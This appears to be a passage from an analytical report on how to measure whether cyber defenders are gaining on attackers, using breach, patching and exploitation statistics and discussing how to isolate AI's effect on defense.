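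Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, offer a framework for judging the whole system instead of one company's network. In their definition, defenders win by shifting advantages away from attackers and making the shift last. They ask what people would observe if that were happening, and sort the answers under three headings:

- *Threat*: attackers have to use harder techniques, rebuild their infrastructure more often, and lose their footholds sooner.
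- *Vulnerability*: software has fewer severe flaws, and users patch faster, so the flaws in active use are newer.
- *Consequence*: there are fewer incidents, smaller losses, and fewer attacks that hit thousands of victims at once.

The framework uses data that companies and agencies already publish. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier quotes Healey as saying that trends matter, not specifics. Looking at trends is a reasonable way to use imperfect data, as long as each source keeps the same definitions from year to year.

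By mid-2025, Healey and Jain had found improvement in threats and vulnerabilities but not in consequences. Among applications scanned by the security company Veracode, the share with none of ten major types of web flaw rose from 32 percent in 2020 to 52 percent in 2025. The time companies took to detect and remove intruders fell from more than 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen days. Yet the median loss per incident was 15 times as high as in 2008.

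After 2008, the largest companies became a third less likely to have an incident, while small businesses became twice as likely to have one. The gap between leading and trailing organizations therefore began long before current AI, so an analyst who finds it in 2026 data shouldn't attribute all of it to AI.

Some indicators could support either side. Attackers' time to exploit newly disclosed flaws fell from 63 days in 2018 to 5 in 2023. Healey and Jain treat this as a positive sign, perhaps because faster patching forced attackers to hurry. But AI that writes exploits quickly would produce the same fall. If attackers speed up while companies patch more slowly, pressure from patching is a poor explanation for the fall.

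### What the latest figures could test

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches. Its patching figures concern vulnerabilities that CISA lists as known to have been exploited. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response company. VulnCheck has newer data on exploitation.

| Indicator | Earlier | Latest | CSF function it could test | Attack stage | Source |
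|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) | Protect: the time available to install a fix | Weaponization and exploitation | VulnCheck |
| Median time to fix a listed flaw fully | 32 days (2024) | 43 days (2025) | Protect (PR.PS-02) | Initial Access | Verizon |
| Share of listed flaws fully fixed | 38% (2024) | 26% (2025) | Protect (PR.PS-02) | Initial Access | Verizon |
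| Median time intruders stay undetected | 11 days (2024) | 14 days (2025) | Detect | Every stage between entry and discovery | Kutscher |
| Share of intrusions that the victim detects first | 43% (2024) | 52% (2025) | Detect | Every stage between entry and discovery | Kutscher |
| Median ransom paid | $150,000 (2025 report) | $139,875 (2026 report) | Recover, in part | Impact | Verizon |

Patching slowed while the workload grew, so the slowdown doesn't mean that companies did less. The median organization had 16 CISA-listed flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Verizon found that organizations fixed 30 percent more flaws before CISA listed them, but these early fixes fell from 17 to 12 percent of the total because the total grew faster.

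The share of flaws that companies fix in the first week may be a more useful figure for judging AI. It has stayed between 30 and 40 percent since 2022. AI that tests updates quickly and reliably should raise it, but writing fixes faster wouldn't, because Verizon starts counting when a scanner detects the flaw on a company's computers.

**Exploitation.** VulnCheck's median of 80 days can't be compared directly with Kutscher's mean time to exploit for 2025, because the two figures come from different cases and use different averages. Kutscher estimates a mean of minus 7 days, which means that attackers struck, on average, a week before a patch existed, but a few flaws exploited long before a patch can pull a mean below zero. VulnCheck also finds that the share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9 percent in 2025 to 23.4 percent in the first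 half of 2026. An analyst should follow one series over time rather than switch between them.

The same applies to counts of exploited flaws. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck lists 495, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239, and CISA's official list has 82. Switching catalogs could change the apparent amount of exploitation by a factor of six in either direction.

**Detection.** The two indicators for Detect conflict, because victims noticed a larger share of intrusions themselves but the median intruder stayed longer. Kutscher thinks attackers probably became better at evasion. A higher proportion of espionage cases, in which intruders stayed for a median of 122 days, could also raise the overall median without any company getting worse at detection.

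A median of 14 days is a poor test of the worked example, in which the intruder reaches the records within hours. A better test would require the times of entry, detection and containment for each intrusion. Kutscher also reports a figure closer to the example's timescale. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, and the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes this drop to the first group installing the second group's tools in advance, which doesn't require AI.

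**Losses.** A company that can restore its own systems has less reason to pay a ransom, so ransom payments partly reflect how well the Recover function works. Verizon reports that 69 percent of ransomware victims didn't pay. But Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organizations hit by ransomware, found that the cost of restoring systems rose while payments fell. Losses in insurance claims also rose, from roughly $60,000 in 2019 to $100,000 in 2024, according to a Verizon infographic (2026).

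Sources disagree about how attackers most often get in. In Verizon's data, exploited flaws are the most common way in, at 31 percent of breaches, while Sophos puts email first. Verizon's figure for stolen credentials fell from 22 to 13 percent, but part of the fall comes from a new category for elaborate deception. Without that category, the figure would have been 16 percent.

Most of these figures can serve only as a baseline for the models of 2026. Verizon's breach data ends in October 2025, and Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that Verizon gathered it before the release of Claude Mythos. Kutscher says Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. An analyst with a balance for 2026 could write down now which way each indicator should move and by how much, so that nobody can pick out the favorable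 indicators after the next reports come out.

### Record patching without a matching rise in attacks

On 22 September 2026, Martin observed that attacks had not risen in line with record patching. Microsoft's June release alone contained 206 patches, its largest ever.

Figures that Google published eight days later complicate this. According to an article on those figures, *Google* (Greig, 2026), monthly disclosures of flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 of the newly disclosed flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate of exploitation was about two-thirds higher. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts the growth in exploitation at almost 100 percent.

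Both accounts could be right, because the number of exploited flaws doesn't determine the number of attacks. Attackers might use one flaw against a single ministry and another against 10,000 companies. If they switch to newer flaws but attack the same number of victims, the count of exploited flaws rises without a rise in attacks. A small or delayed rise in attacks has several possible explanations.

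| Possible explanation | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Defenders fix flaws before attackers can use them | Attackers exploit fewer AI-found flaws than similar flaws found by people, and users install fixes sooner |
| Attackers already had more targets than they could handle | Attacks per criminal group stay flat until AI takes over the later stages |
| The attacks are still to come | Flaws disclosed in summer 2026 catch up with older ones when compared at the same age |
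| Attacks have risen, but victims haven't noticed | Decoy systems and criminal markets show a rise that victims' reports don't |
| Many of the new flaws are of little use to attackers | Severe flaws that work over the internet grow more slowly than the total |
| Police action and unpaid ransoms discourage criminals | Ransomware stalls while espionage grows |

The first explanation is the most encouraging for defenders. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, VulnCheck researcher Garrity says that frontier models are, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. But attackers exploited AI-found flaws about as often as other flaws in the first half of 2026, and companies were installing fixes more slowly in the most recent data. Garrity could still be right if the AI-found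 flaws were more attractive to attackers to begin with, so they need to be compared with similar flaws found by other means.

The second explanation has better support. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that attackers were short of skilled people long before they were short of vulnerable companies. Verizon's data fit this, since 60 to 70 percent of listed flaws were still open a week after detection in every year it studied. More flaws don't help a criminal group that can't work through the existing ones. If this explanation is right, the calm will end when AI can do the rest of the attack, even if defenders patch just as many flaws.

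The third possibility, a delayed rise in exploitation, is hard to rule out so soon. The median time from publication to known exploitation is 80 days, so half of the flaws that attackers eventually exploit may take longer. For a flaw published on 31 August, 80 days ended on 19 November, two months after Martin's article. VulnCheck found about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, a steady number despite the growth in disclosures. Repeating that count for July and August would be a quick check for a delayed rise. Chismon's argument that attackers can use AI agents more freely would also fit a delay, if attackers need time to build them.

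Google's analysts attribute the rise in exploitation to attackers using dangerous flaws quickly, not to a surge in previously unknown ones. Greig quotes one of them as saying that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare a program before and after a patch than to discover flaws themselves. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that one of its researchers used Claude Sonnet 3.5, an old model, to exploit several serious published flaws within hours, given only their descriptions and the software's public change history. Record numbers of patches could therefore help attackers for as long as users leave them uninstalled. To test this, an analyst could compare the exploitation of flaws whose fixes are public with that of similar flaws whose fixes are hidden in closed software.

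### Isolating AI's effect

Suppose companies take an average of 40 days to install fixes. A tenth of them adopt an AI system and cut this to 30 days. Over the same year, the number of flaws grows and the other companies slow to 46 days. The overall average rises to 44.4 days, so the national indicator gets worse even though the AI system works.

Comparing the adopters with their own past gives a gain of 10 days. Comparing their change with that of the other companies gives 16 days, which is a better estimate if both groups would have slowed down equally without AI. That is a big assumption, because early adopters tend to have more money and better staff. A developer with more applicants than places could remove most of the problem by choosing at random who gets access first. Successive expansions of a program like Project Glasswing would be a good opportunity to do this.

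Comparing intrusions at companies with and without the AI system can also mislead, because attackers may move from one group to the other. Suppose adopters suffer 10 fewer intrusions because attackers move on to the other companies, which suffer 10 more. The total is unchanged, but an analyst who compared only the two groups would find a difference of 20 and might mistake it for a benefit to the country. The analyst therefore also needs to check the total and whether the companies without AI became worse off.

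CSIS proposes a national breach-tracking system overseen by CISA, with a new research center to apply consistent definitions and publish quarterly trends. Testing a balance by stage would require each report to include the times of entry, detection and containment, the furthest stage the intruder reached, and the AI systems the victim was using. It would also require data on similar companies that reported no breach. If 30 of 100 breached companies used AI, it would look protective with 60 percent adoption among all similar companies and harmful with only 10 percent.

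CSIS also sees breach tracking as an implicit report card on companies' defenses. Like any count of intrusions, it could penalize companies that are better at detecting them. Grading companies on how far intruders got before being detected would reduce this problem, although a company that detects no intrusions would still have a clean record.
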